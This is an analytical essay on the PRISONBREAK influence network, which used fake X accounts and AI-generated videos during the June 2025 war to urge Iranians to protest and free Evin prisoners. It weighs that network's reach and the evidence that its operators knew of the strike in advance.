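The first known instruction came two days later, when the accounts wrote that the Islamic Republic was "stealing our money to escape with its officials", told followers to go to cash machines and urged them to rise up. The next day, the forged BBC headline about fleeing officials seemed to confirm the story. Withdrawing cash carries little physical danger, and a cautious family might do it in wartime even if they believed nothing the accounts said about revolution.

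From 20 to 22 June the network promoted its nightly balcony protest under the hashtag "8 o'clock cry". Iranians had protested this way during the revolution of 1978 and 1979, when they shouted "Allahu Akbar" ("God is greatest") from their rooftops at night. They did so again after the disputed election of 2009, and during the protests of 2022 they shouted slogans against Khamenei from roofs and windows.

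Shouting from balconies at night suits a repressive country because darkness partly hides the protesters, while everyone nearby can hear how many neighbours agree. People usually want to know how many others will join before they do, since the police can arrest one person on a balcony much more easily than a whole district. The network's posts and videos exaggerated how many people were taking part, so anyone who believed them would have thought joining was safer than it was.

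The balcony campaign is hard to tie to a particular event. It began a week into the war, two days after the authorities cut off most internet traffic. Fittarelli and colleagues describe it as an apparent build-up to the Evin deepfake, and the network's first post about the Evin explosions carried both the balcony hashtag and one meaning "We don't forget". But two accounts resumed posting balcony clips at about nine that evening, which suggests that the nightly protest was also a campaign in its own right.

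### "Free Evin"

At 12:36 p.m. on 23 June, 18 minutes after the bombing reportedly ended, the network began telling the people of Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners. Myers and colleagues write that posts urging Iranians to free the inmates appeared hours before the strike, but they do not identify the accounts. The earliest such call that Fittarelli's team found in the network is the one at 12:36.

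Some real Iranians also saw the strike as an attempt to free the prisoners. A Tehran resident sent WITNESS a genuine video of smoke over the prison that day with the message "They are trying to open Evin." Alimardani and Gregory, who report this, say many Iranians saw the breaking of the gates as a symbol of hope. The network therefore appealed to a wish that many people already had.

The operation's assurances about safety were much less reasonable. Some posts said "the attack will end now", which implies that it was still under way, while others said "the area is safe". An ordinary resident could not have known that no more bombs were coming. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel is not known to have given any warning before the strikes, so residents had no reason to expect an announcement when they ended.

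The bombing of the prison seems to have ended by then, but the network was telling people to cross a city under attack. At 1:21 p.m. Israel's defence minister, posting as israel_katz (2025), wrote that the army was "now striking with unprecedented force" in the heart of Tehran. The targets he listed included Evin, the headquarters of the Basij militia and other security buildings. He may have used "now" loosely, since the strikes on Evin had ended an hour earlier.

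The prison was not safe either. Israeli air raids resumed that night, while shackled prisoners were still waiting in lines and on buses. Iranian police said the next day that their bomb squad had removed two unexploded "missiles" from the grounds.

### What people found at the prison

When Ali Asadollahi, a poet whose sister was an inmate at Evin, reached the prison's main gate, armed men on motorbikes were already sealing off the area and pushing back a crowd. His brother-in-law, Kayvan Mohtadi, who had been released from Evin a year earlier, also drove there. According to the London Review of Books, Mohtadi saw a guard raise his rifle at a few prisoners who were trying to leave. A senior officer recognised them from the financial crimes ward and stopped the guard, telling him, "Shoot only if you see political prisoners."

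The network was asking the public to bring out those same political prisoners.

Security officers then made waiting relatives identify themselves, explain why they had come and say whom they knew inside. The London Review article wrongly puts the strike in the early morning, but other evidence supports its description of the cordon. The wife of another inmate says in The New Arab's *Families of inmates seek answers after Israel's 'apocalyptic' strike* that she rushed to the gates when she heard the news. Security forces were already there and would not let families get close.

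*Firsthand Account from Evin Prisoners* (2025), published by the Center for Human Rights in Iran, contains a letter about conditions inside the prison from two political prisoners, Abolfazl Qadyani and Mehdi Mahmoudian. They write that at about 2 p.m. security agents aimed guns at the chests and foreheads of prisoners who were helping the wounded, then forced inmates back into their damaged ward. At about 5 p.m. the agents gave the prisoners in the ward ten minutes to get ready to leave and threatened to shoot them if they didn't. Guards later chained about 550 men in pairs and marched them over the rubble in the dark.

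In the women's ward, an officer pointed to the towers and the hills and said snipers had orders to shoot at anything that moved. He was trying to persuade the women to accept a transfer, so he may have exaggerated. But a crowd coming to free the prisoners would have had to get past armed men who had just lost colleagues and feared a mass escape.

Fittarelli and colleagues say the network failed to drive Iranians to Evin. The people in these accounts went there to look for relatives. Some inmates did escape without help from the public, but Newsday reports that the judiciary said they were all serving time for minor offences. If so, the escapees were not the dissidents the network had talked about.

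### The danger of arrest

Anyone who followed the network's calls risked prison, even if they got home unhurt. Iranian authorities have killed hundreds of people and jailed thousands while putting down protests since 2009, according to the Daily Herald. The war made them even less tolerant. On the day of the Evin strike, the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Lives of Prisoners in Iran in Immediate Danger* (2025) warned that the authorities were arresting hundreds of people and that the judiciary had promised to speed up their cases.

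Mostafa Mehraeen, a university lecturer, published an open letter calling for an end to the war and for senior leaders, including Khamenei, to step down. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities arrested him within hours, on 15 June. He was in one of Evin's security sections when the bombs fell, and his family had no news of him for at least 11 days after his arrest. His appeal was much milder than shouting for Khamenei's death or breaking open a prison.

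Between 16 June and 6 August Iran also executed at least seven men accused of spying for Israel or having ties to it. A prosecutor could easily have made the same accusation against someone who helped prisoners escape just after an Israeli air strike. If Israel ran the network, that person would have been following Israeli instructions without knowing it.

The balcony protest looked safer, but real participants could still be identified by their neighbours and arrested. The invented Iranians who claimed to be shouting from their own balconies did not face that risk.

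### After the ceasefire

The ceasefire of 24 June undercut predictions that the government would soon collapse. Some of the network's accounts questioned the ceasefire and urged followers to keep going until the government fell. Others posed as workers complaining of unpaid wages, a complaint that would still make sense after the bombing stopped.

The network then turned to water and electricity shortages. Iran was in the fifth year of a drought. In early August the authorities closed many government offices to save power during a heatwave, and reservoir levels had dropped dramatically, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Israeli PM calls on Iranians to ‘take to the streets’* (2025). The network had previously invented a crisis. This one was real, but the network still used AI to illustrate it. It was still posting about both shortages in October.

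The posts about the water crisis that Fittarelli and colleagues describe encourage anger and revolution but do not tell anyone to go to a particular place. The most specific and most dangerous instructions came earlier, on 23 June.

### Real grievances and invented supporters

Iranians already knew, without a foreign influence operation, that their taps were running dry and that their government jailed its critics. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had warned of severe water shortages, according to Fox News' *Israeli leader sends a message to the people of Iran* (2025). A defender of the network could say that it only repeated what millions of people already thought, and that the complaints were no less true because of who was behind them.

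That is a fair defence of the criticism, but not of the invented evidence that other Iranians were already rising up, which could have led people to take risks they would otherwise have refused. It also does not justify hiding who was behind the calls for revolt. The network gave its readers instructions during a war, and they had no way of knowing whether the instructions came from a neighbour or from one of the governments fighting it.

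In August, Netanyahu called on Iranians to rise up and offered help with water. Sinaiee (2025) reports in *Netanyahu stirs debate in Iran with 'rise up' call, water pledge* that responses ranged from praise to ridicule. Because the appeal was openly his, Iranians could weigh it against the fact that he had bombed their country two months earlier, which they could not do with a post from an invented persona such as @KarNiloufar.

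Hiding an Israeli connection would have been especially useful after the 23 June strike on Evin Prison. According to a photo caption in The Star's *A war beyond the bombs* (2025), the strike became a rallying cry against Israel even among the Iranian government's domestic critics.

After the war began, the prisoners and their families had instead repeatedly asked the authorities to release inmates temporarily or move them somewhere safer. Reza Valizadeh, a journalist in Ward 8, cited a 1986 resolution that allowed conditional release or bail in wartime. Qadyani and Mahmoudian estimate that financial prisoners and those eligible for leave or bail made up about 80% of the inmates. The authorities refused. After the strike, the two men condemned both Israel and the Islamic Republic and described themselves as caught between "foreign beasts and domestic torturers".

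Opponents of the government also disagree about what should replace it. Some of the network's accounts promoted Reza Pahlavi, but Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention him when they describe the calls to protest from balconies or free the prisoners, and a republican could have answered either call. The "brave, new leader" promised in the video of protests and executions is unnamed, so the promise should not be counted as support for Pahlavi without other evidence.

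### What Israeli and American leaders were saying

The network's messages most resembled Netanyahu's. On 13 June he told Iranians that Israel was "clearing the path for you to achieve your freedom", according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu to Iranian people* (2025). He called this their opportunity to stand up, and quoted the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" in English and Persian. Unlike the network, he did not tell them where or when to act.

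Sa'ar's post about Evin was vaguer, celebrating freedom without asking anyone in Tehran to do anything. JNS reports that he tagged Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose slogan he was quoting.

Ynetnews' *Iran says 5 inmates at Evin prison were killed in Israel's airstrike*, published the following month, says Israel attacked the prison to encourage political prisoners to escape. If that was the aim, the network's posts matched it more closely than the ministers' public explanations did.

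American statements matched the network's only briefly. On 22 June Trump asked online why there wouldn't be a "Regime change" if Iran's leaders could not make the country great again. Fortune (2025) describes this as something of a reversal of what his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said that morning. The next day the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, suggested a new government might come from a local uprising, NOTUS reports. But on 24 June Trump told reporters that regime change brings chaos and said, "I don't want it," according to The Washington Times (2025).

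Netanyahu (2025) also spoke of success that day, telling Israelis in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed the threats of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Meanwhile, the network was telling Iranians to fight on. This difference does not rule out either government, because a government can covertly pursue aims it would rather not announce.

By August the public and covert messages were similar again. On 12 August Netanyahu put a jug of water on the table, compared Iran's thirst for water with its thirst for freedom, and told Iranians to "take to the streets", according to Iran International's *Netanyahu urges Iranians to ‘take risks for freedom,’ hints at more war*. The fake "Baraye", with its verses about water, appeared on YouTube the next day.

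The timing suggests a possible link, but the network had posted its video of Khamenei stealing a baby's water two weeks before Netanyahu's speech, so it was not simply following him. Netanyahu had also been sending Iranians messages about water since 2018. Because the shortage was widely reported, two unconnected campaigns could easily have chosen the same subject.

During the 2026 war Netanyahu became more explicit, telling Iranians that they had a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" to remove the government, according to JNS. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to a senior Israeli official, Israel also hacked a popular prayer app to urge Iranian soldiers to defect. The same story says that Israel sent Iranian officials videos of the bombing after the 2025 Evin strike, but it does not mention the PRISONBREAK accounts.

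## Platforms, amplification and reach

Most of PRISONBREAK's calls for revolt reached very few people. Some of its posts drew tens of thousands of views on X, usually with little visible response. Only the Evin clip spread widely, largely because Israel's foreign minister and major news organisations shared it.

### Where the network posted

All 53 known accounts were on X. Fittarelli and colleagues list only three addresses on other platforms. One is the YouTube channel that hosted the fake "Baraye", and another is an Instagram account of @TelAviv_Tehran, which was not part of the network. The third is a Telegram address, Womens1404, which @KarNiloufar linked from its profile. 1404 is probably the Iranian calendar year that began in March 2025, two years after @KarNiloufar joined X. The researchers do not report what appeared at the Telegram address or how many people used it.

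This list partly reflects where the researchers looked. Linvill's team started from X accounts and had large-scale data only for X, so they could easily have missed related accounts on Instagram or Telegram.

X was an awkward choice for reaching ordinary Iranians because Iran has blocked the site since 2009, and people there need a VPN or similar tool to open it. X is much better for reaching exiles, foreign politicians and journalists.

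### How the accounts looked for an audience

The network often posted in X Communities, the site's user-run discussion groups, where members can come across a post without following its author. Three were for opponents of the Iranian government: the Constitutionalist Association (2,900 members), the Iranian Youth Union (6,700) and a group named after Mahsa Amini (5,400). The largest, with 17,600 members, was a Persian-language "Follow Back" group, whose members promise to follow one another.

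Members of the political groups already wanted the government gone, so they were likely to repost the material but did not need persuading. The Follow Back group could make an obscure account look established, but its members had joined to gain followers and may have had no interest in politics. On 30 June, @persiancat4587 used the Follow Back group for a post about economic hardship.

The four groups had 32,600 members in total, but the real audience was probably much smaller, because some people will have belonged to more than one group and many members of any online group rarely look at it. As a rough indication, the network posted the YouTube link to the fake "Baraye" in Communities with more than 15,000 members, but the video had only 466 views when Citizen Lab wrote its report. Even if every view came from a different member, only about 3% of members clicked the link.

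Fittarelli and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts also reposted one another. At least seven shared @Sepideh7895's balcony video, in which the picture loops while the chanting continues. Reposting puts a video in front of each account's followers and makes it look more popular, but it adds few new viewers if those followers are mostly other fake accounts. The researchers collected follower data but did not publish the numbers, so it is unclear how much reposting helped the network.

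Some posts tagged news organisations, a way to notify them of the material and invite them to use it. On 13 June @Eldenminareza tagged BBC Persian and VOA Farsi in a video, and the next day @Nedakkkhal tagged Iran International and another Persian-language broadcaster, Manoto. Fittarelli and colleagues discuss the tagging in connection with the Evin clip's success with the press, but both of their examples predate the clip by more than a week. The network was therefore already seeking press attention in the first two days of the war. There is no report that any of the four broadcasters used the videos.

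The operators may also have paid for promotion. Accounts that appear to sell engagement reposted material from both the network and @TelAviv_Tehran, which suggests that someone bought reposts. But sellers also have a reason to share political posts for free, since an account that reposts only paid material is easier to spot. The researchers report no evidence that the operators bought advertising from X itself.

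### What the view counts mean

Fittarelli and colleagues give figures for only a few posts:

| Material | Views | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Second Evin video, with a call to free the prisoners | 46,000 | More than 3,500 likes |
| Balcony-chant videos, 20 to 22 June | 20,000 to 60,000 per post | Limited, in the one example described |
| Fake "Baraye" on YouTube | 466 | 287 subscribers to the channel |
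| Other calls to go to Evin | Very few; no figure given | Virtually no organic engagement |

X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user does not play the video, and one person can account for several views. YouTube tries to count people who choose to watch, so its 466 views are not directly comparable with 46,000 on X. Accounts also posted the fake "Baraye" video directly on X, but its view counts there are unpublished. The video's total audience was therefore larger than the YouTube figure suggests, though perhaps not by much.

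Likes are better evidence of interest than views, if they come from real people. The second Evin video received about one like for every 13 views, a high rate for X, where most people scroll past most posts. Its call for "kids" to free their "loved ones", as CyberScoop quotes it, may have moved opponents of the government, or someone could have bought the likes. Outsiders cannot check who liked the post because X made that information private in 2024.

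The timing of the likes on the second Evin video could help show whether they were genuine. *Manufacturing opposition* (Zain and Mahmoud, 2026) describes a Haaretz investigation of suspicious accounts that promoted posts by the Israeli minister Gila Gamliel. Engagement was concentrated in the first minutes after each post and did not carry over to other platforms. Genuine engagement usually builds more gradually as people share a post. Nobody has published a timeline of the likes on the Evin video.

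The balcony videos, by contrast, had many views but little engagement. A post by @kavehhhame on 22 June, for example, had more than 25,000 views. Views from Communities or purchased views could explain this, as could fear. An Iranian using a real account might agree with "Death to Khamenei" but not want to be seen reposting it, since the authorities have prosecuted people for what they post online. Low engagement therefore does not prove that viewers disagreed.

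The view counts also don't show where the viewers were. The balcony campaign took place during the internet shutdown, so many of them were probably Iranians abroad, who could not join the protest in Tehran even if they sympathised with it.

The shutdown left people badly informed even about their own neighbourhoods. After some service returned on 21 June, a resident of Sattar Khan, in Tehran, sent a WhatsApp message saying that everything was fine and Israel "has nothing to do with us". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published the message, notes that an Israeli strike had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family there only days earlier. Someone that cut off was unlikely to see a post from @KarNiloufar, but would have had trouble checking it if they did.

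Some descriptions of the operation claim a wider reach than the published figures support. CyberScoop calls the fake bank-queue video "widely circulated", and Zain and Mahmoud write that such videos spread widely. The videos may have reached a large audience, but Citizen Lab's report gives no view counts for them.

Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* examines a different campaign, which promoted the hashtag #FreeThePersianPeople on X during the protests of January 2026. The investigation covered 4,370 posts, 94% of them reposts, and found no more than 170 accounts writing original material. It nevertheless says that the campaign reached more than 18 million users. Analytics companies often estimate reach by adding up the followers of everyone who posted, which gives the number of people who could have seen a post. If Al Jazeera's figure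 was calculated this way, far fewer people may have actually seen the hashtag.

### Belief and action

Even an accurate count of viewers would not show how many believed the posts. Some people share a video because they think it is real, others to mock it or ask whether it is true. Measuring belief would require interviews or a survey, and nobody appears to have done either for PRISONBREAK.

Nobody is known to have gone to Evin Prison because of the network's posts. It is harder to tell whether the posts led anyone to join the balcony protest. Some Iranians may have shouted from their homes that week, but they could have got the idea from friends, exiled activists or memories of earlier protests.

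Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025) reports that Alberto Fittarelli, the lead researcher, told *The Iran Podcast* that the operators were trying to fake grassroots support for a wholly artificial campaign that "never had any traction in real life". This fits the evidence about Evin, where the calls to free the prisoners visibly failed. It is less certain that the campaign had no effect on what people thought, because a post can make someone more fearful or more hopeful without any effect that a researcher could see.

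Even without starting a revolt, the network's invented Iranians could have persuaded foreign journalists or politicians that the government was close to collapse. A small audience would have been enough if it included such people. The operators tagged broadcasters, which suggests they wanted that kind of audience. But the Evin clip is the only PRISONBREAK item known to have fooled the foreign press.

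### Why the Evin clip went further

CBS News reports that the clip was circulating on X and other platforms within minutes of the attack. After Sa'ar and several large news organisations used it, its potential audience was far bigger than any recorded for the network's own posts.

The published evidence does not show where the news outlets found the video, though CyberScoop writes that the network's post tricked them. Amnesty traced the video to Persian-language Telegram channels, so Sa'ar's staff and the journalists could have got it there, from @KarNiloufar, or from someone else. Fittarelli and colleagues do not trace it from the network to Sa'ar or any newsroom. They also give no view count for @KarNiloufar's original post, so their report does not show whether many people saw that copy.

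The network's operators may have made the clip and supplied it to the Telegram channels, which would make them more responsible for it reaching the news, but this is unproven. If they only found the clip and posted it early, it might have reached the news without them.

DW concludes that many users and news organisations fell for the clip because there really had been an attack on the prison. The network's other posts lacked this advantage. The balcony videos were also less attractive to editors, since even genuine footage of a dark rooftop with people shouting makes poor television.

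The network's message did not necessarily spread with the clip. A newspaper that used the six seconds of video did so to illustrate a report about an air strike, and its readers did not also receive the instruction to go to Evin and free the prisoners. That instruction appeared in separate posts that hardly anyone saw. The second Evin video combined pictures with the instruction and had 46,000 recorded views.

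### What X did

Citizen Lab sent X its list of accounts only two days before publishing its report, so the lack of a reply by publication means little. But a copy of the web version saved in July 2026 still records no reply. The AI Incident Database's timeline also ends with the notice to X and the report's publication.

X may have suspended some or all of the 53 accounts without announcing it. Their public profile pages would show whether it has, but no one appears to have published the results of such a check. The last confirmed activity is from early October 2025, when CyberScoop described the campaign as still active.

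The record is clearer for two other groups of accounts. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) exposed at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which posed as people in the Americas, Britain and Ireland. The study came from the Clemson research centre that first noticed PRISONBREAK. The Jerusalem Post reports that most of the Iranian accounts on X were suspended after the study came out.

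X itself found the other group. The Free Press Journal's *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts* describes a man in Pakistan who controlled 31 hacked accounts, renamed them on 27 February 2026 and used them to post AI-generated war videos. X suspended the accounts and cut off their income from the site.

These cases are too few and too different to prove that X treats a network serving Israel more leniently than one serving Iran, though they might suggest it. The United States lists the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, which gives an American company a legal reason to remove accounts tied to them. The man in Pakistan was using stolen accounts that could earn money from X. The PRISONBREAK network had no confirmed owner, though X's rules against inauthentic engagement apply regardless of who is responsible. A fair comparison would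 also require knowing whether the PRISONBREAK accounts are still on X.

### No recorded role in the events of 2026

There is no published evidence that PRISONBREAK accounts took part in the protests of January 2026 or the war that began on 28 February.

Researchers found other influence campaigns during the protests. The main accounts named in Al Jazeera's investigation, including "Rhythm of X" and "Nioh Berg", are not on Citizen Lab's list. On the other side, FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026) describes a network, probably linked to the Iranian government, that tried to discredit and intimidate protesters. Zain and Mahmoud's February review of Israeli online campaigns against Iran mentions PRISONBREAK only in connection with the June 2025 war.

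Al Jazeera reproduces a message from Reza Pahlavi asking Iranians to chant at 8 p.m. on 8 and 9 January, either in the streets or from their homes. The PRISONBREAK network had chosen the same hour for its balcony protest seven months earlier. This isn't evidence that the network had returned, because eight in the evening is an obvious hour for this long-established form of protest and Pahlavi made the appeal in his own name.

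*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) examines how another shutdown, during the protests, affected access to information. If the PRISONBREAK accounts were active that month, they would again have struggled to reach people inside the country.

The lack of evidence may also mean that nobody has looked carefully. Al Jazeera found that "Rhythm of X" had changed its username five times since 2024, and a search for the old PRISONBREAK usernames would miss any accounts that had also changed theirs. X gives each account a number that stays the same when the username changes. Citizen Lab collected these numbers but published only the usernames and joining dates, so an outsider would first have to recover the numbers from archived posts.

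## The timing on 23 June 2025 and the question of advance knowledge

The network posted the fake Evin clip less than an hour after the bombing of the prison began. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the operators very probably knew about the attack beforehand, and much of their case for Israeli involvement depends on this.

The timing is consistent with advance knowledge but does not prove it. Someone reacting to the news could have made the clip in time, and a Telegram channel may have had the clip before the network did.

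### The minute-by-minute record

All times are Tehran time (UTC+3:30). Times given to the second come from the posts' timestamps or ID numbers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | Start of the period in which Human Rights Watch places the strikes |
| 11:52:37 | @kavehhhame mentions an explosion at Evin, the network's first known post about it |
| 12:05:43 | @KarNiloufar posts the Evin clip |
| 12:06:37 | An unrelated account posts the first genuine video of the aftermath that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X |
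| 12:09:02 | @TelAviv_Tehran posts its own AI-generated video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | End of the period in which Human Rights Watch places the strikes |
| 12:36 | The network starts calling on people to free the prisoners |
| 13:05:34 | @KarNiloufar posts the second Evin video |
| 13:10:22 | Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posts the Evin clip |
| 13:21 | Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, confirms the attack |

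Sa'ar posted the clip almost 65 minutes after @KarNiloufar did. He was also 11 minutes ahead of Katz's confirmation, not behind it.

The first time in the table, 11:17, is the least certain. Human Rights Watch does not explain which of its sources it used to set the start of the period. A bomb may have hit the prison at 11:17, or that may only be the earliest time one could have hit.

Several accounts that Human Rights Watch collected put explosions at around noon. The singer Danial Moghaddam, whom the authorities had detained the day before, said the walls and ceiling of the quarantine section partly collapsed at about that time. Shadows in two videos from a street north of the prison also point to noon. All of this evidence could relate to later strikes in a long attack. But if the bombing began at 11:45, for example, anyone reacting to it had about 20 minutes to produce the clip, and advance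 knowledge becomes much more likely. If it began after 11:52, @kavehhhame wrote about an explosion before the bombing started.

Nobody has published the time when Israel hit the main gate. A dated recording of the gate still standing at 12:06 would mean that the clip showed the gate's destruction before it happened.

### The argument and its premises

Fittarelli and colleagues do not set out their argument formally, but it runs roughly like this:

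1. The clip appeared while the strikes were still under way.
2. Making such material takes preparation.
3. Nobody without warning could have prepared it in time.
4. The operators therefore knew about the attack beforehand.

On the third step, they accept that it is "conceivable" that a professional group made the content quickly with no notice, but they think advance knowledge is more likely. In their conclusions they go further and call it "highly unlikely" that any third party without such knowledge could have done it. The argument therefore depends on how difficult it was to make the content quickly without notice.

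The clip probably appeared during the attack, though Amnesty International puts the strikes between 11 a.m. and noon, which would mean the clip appeared nearly six minutes after they ended. The best evidence that the strikes ended later is a phone call that Human Rights Watch dated to noon, in which Mohammad Nourizad, a political prisoner in Ward 8, told relatives "they just hit us again". The call shows that the bombing was continuing at noon, but not that it lasted until 12:05.

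Those few minutes matter little, because the time available to make the clip started when the first bomb fell, or when the maker heard about it, whether or not the bombing had ended.

### Could someone have made the clip in 48 minutes?

Counting from 11:17, a maker without advance warning would have had 48 minutes and 43 seconds to hear about the strike, find a photograph of the gate, animate it, edit the result and post it.

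News of the attack could have left the prison quickly even though most Iranians had little internet access. Kayvan Mohtadi, the former prisoner who drove to Evin that day, wrote that the men's wards were in contact with the outside from the beginning. Chamsai (2025) shared his account on Facebook the next day. People living nearby could also hear the explosions.

Finding the photograph required no inside access, since the one DW identified had been online for two years. The gate was also an obvious choice, because outsiders can photograph it but not the wards. Israel's strike on the gate is therefore only modest evidence that the maker knew the targets in advance.

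Generating six seconds of video could take very little time by June 2025. The developers of LTX-Video, one of the image-to-video models already public, reported that it could produce five seconds of video in two seconds on a high-end Nvidia processor. The resolution was modest but sufficient for a fake security recording. Commercial services were slower, partly because users had to queue, but a paying customer would normally have waited minutes rather than hours. An expert quoted in Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* says convincing war footage takes minutes to make, but the comment is about the 2026 war, when the tools were better.

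The maker might have spent five minutes finding the photograph, 15 on several attempts at the explosion, and ten removing the colour and adding grain and a camera label, or half an hour in total. These are guesses, but they leave room for error within 48 minutes. Half an hour would be too long if the maker first heard of the strike when @kavehhhame posted about it, because the clip followed 13 minutes later. A skilled person with the software already open might still have managed it in that time.

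Researchers could improve on these guesses by giving several video editors the photograph and a generator from June 2025, telling them what to make, and timing them. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The network's posting normally rose sharply at 10:30 a.m. Tehran time, so the attack came during its busy hours, when the operators were probably working.

Misleading videos also commonly appear this soon after an event. EBU Spotlight estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes after news breaks before old, unrelated videos overwhelm the genuine ones. The Evin clip had to be made, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to repost an old video, so its speed is unusual, though not extraordinary.

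The first genuine video that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X was posted 54 seconds after the fake. Most of the country was struggling to get online, so someone abroad with a fast connection had a large advantage over a witness in Tehran. Nourizad's phone call, for example, became public only at 1:30 p.m., an hour and a half after he made it. The researchers also searched only X for genuine footage, so they may have missed an earlier video on Telegram.

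The clip's mistakes are weak evidence that it was made in a rush. It shows bare shrubs in June, and a team with several days to prepare could have chosen one of the summer photographs of the prison available online. But the network also made careless mistakes when no military operation set the deadline, such as the tattoo errors in the fake "Baraye".

@TelAviv_Tehran posted a different AI-generated video of the burning prison three minutes and 19 seconds after the clip appeared. If one team was behind both, it had two videos of the same prison ready within 52 minutes of 11:17, which makes preparation more likely. If the accounts were unrelated, two groups each produced an AI video of Evin in that time. Unless both had inside information, this would show that working so quickly was not very hard. Fittarelli and colleagues have only medium confidence that the accounts were coordinated, so their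 evidence does not rule out this second possibility.

### Is the second Evin video better evidence?

The second Evin video, which includes footage of abused detainees, took more work to make, and Fittarelli and colleagues think it shows "the hallmarks of professional editing". It appeared within an hour of the end of the bombing, which they argue strongly suggests prior knowledge of the bombing.

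An editor could have started work as soon as news of the attack arrived, so the hour after the bombing ended understates the time available. Counting from 11:17, there were 108 minutes, and someone who started at 11:52 still had 73. Television newsrooms routinely edit short reports in less time than that, and an experienced editor with suitable footage already collected could do the same.

The operators could easily have had a folder of footage of abused prisoners already. They had been posting against the Iranian government for five months, and such footage would have been useful to them whether or not anyone bombed Evin Prison. They could have edited most of the video in May for some other purpose and added a few seconds about the strike on the day it happened.

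Therefore, only the parts that refer specifically to the attack matter. Fittarelli and colleagues do not separate these from the rest, or give the video's length or the number of AI-generated shots. If the video contained several minutes of new material about the strike, it would be stronger evidence than the clip. Based on what they have published, the two are about equally strong, because the video took more work but its makers had more than twice as long to produce it.

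The network's assurances that the area was safe could also suggest inside information, since someone who knew the attack plan would have known when the attack was over. But some of the posts implied that it was still going on, a mistake that someone who knew the plan should not have made. The operators may have noticed a lull, or not cared whether the area was safe.

### Preparing without a tip-off

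The operators could also have prepared material about Evin because they thought Israel might bomb it, without knowing whether or when it would. In that case, a clip made in advance would not show that they had any contact with the Israeli military.

People had reason to think the prison was at risk. The week before the strike, Israel had told people to leave part of Tehran, and Evin lay on the edge of the evacuation zone. William Christou of The Guardian reported on the day of the attack that when Mehraveh Khandan heard about the order, she thought first of her father, the human rights activist Reza Khandan, who was imprisoned there.

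Mohtadi made a more specific claim, writing that "they" had announced the attack on the entrance gate a few days earlier and that he had passed the information on. Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, archived Chamsai's copy of his account with an automatic English translation. In the Persian, which is slightly stronger, Mohtadi wrote that they had announced "exactly" an attack on the gate.

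Mohtadi does not say who "they" were. The preceding sentence is about Israel, so he probably meant Israel or people speaking for it, but he could have meant an anonymous account or a rumour. He was also writing the day after the strike, when a vague threat might have seemed more precise than it had been. If he did pass on the announcement at the time, there should be an earlier, dated message from him, which would be much better evidence than his recollection.

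Other accounts make a widely known public announcement unlikely. Human Rights Watch knows of no advance warning, and according to the London Review of Books the attack surprised Iranians. Mohtadi's brother-in-law, Ali Asadollahi, had been reassuring worried relatives. But a threat could have circulated among a few people who didn't believe it.

If there was a public announcement, anyone who saw it could have made a video of the gate exploding and waited. A video prepared in advance would then be much weaker evidence of secret knowledge. But if the announcement came from the people behind the network, it would support the case against them, because they would have predicted the target days ahead.

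Posts from before the bombing would be better evidence of advance knowledge than any quickly made video. Myers and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* that such posts existed but did not reproduce them. Linvill spoke to them for that article and co-wrote the Citizen Lab report less than three months later, but the earliest Evin post in the report is from 11:52. If his team had found earlier posts from the network, it would have had good reason to include them.

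The posts may have come from other accounts. The reporters or their sources may also have confused two time zones. @KarNiloufar's post with the clip has a timestamp of 08:35 UTC, and anyone who compared that with a strike at 11:17 Tehran time without converting it would have thought the post came more than two and a half hours before the strike.

An Israeli operative also reportedly warned the prison's director, Hedayatollah Farzadi. According to The Week's *Iran's Evin prison chief fled its premises moments before Israeli strike* (2025), a message to Farzadi's son said "It will happen in a few minutes" and demanded the release of political prisoners. The story comes from Fox News, which relied on an unnamed source and a picture of the alleged WhatsApp exchange. The source said the son contacted his uncle, who drove to the prison and collected Farzadi before the bombs fell. This would have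 been difficult in a few minutes unless the uncle was already close by.

If the message is genuine, at least one Israeli messaging Iranians knew when the attack would happen. That would make it more plausible that people making Israeli propaganda also knew, but it would not show that they did, or that they ran this network.

Mohtadi suspected that part of the Iranian state also had advance notice, partly because the prison suddenly cancelled all leave that day, though a prison might do this in wartime for many reasons. Iranian authorities and state media have named 41 staff who died, so if anyone in charge did know, the warning did not reach most of the staff.

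### The copy on Telegram

The network may not have been the first to post the clip, which is the most serious gap in the argument. ABC News reported that GetReal's forensic team traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", which posted it with the text "Now is the time to help the prisoners".

Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention the channel, and they call @KarNiloufar "the original video sharer". Linvill gave a different account in July, telling Myers and colleagues that the clip appeared almost immediately on X and Telegram and then spread through a coordinated network of fake accounts. If so, the network may have picked up a video already in circulation.

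Neither the time of the Telegram post nor the identity of whoever runs the channel appears to be public. The channel's name resembles that of Iran Human Rights, the monitoring group in Oslo, but no published evidence connects them.

GetReal's use of "earliest" does not establish which post came first. The company looked into the clip in June, before anyone had publicly identified the network, and may never have seen @KarNiloufar's post. In that case, "earliest" would mean the earliest copy it knew about. If it did compare the two posts, the Telegram post must have come before 12:05:43.

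If the clip appeared on Telegram first, @KarNiloufar could have downloaded and reposted it within a minute, without preparation or warning. The speed of the X post would then not show whether the operators knew of the attack in advance, and the case against them would have to rest on the second Evin video and the network's other behaviour. Suspicion would shift to whoever made the clip, who would have had less than 48 minutes to make it. A Telegram post from before 11:17 would be close to proof that its author knew an attack was coming.

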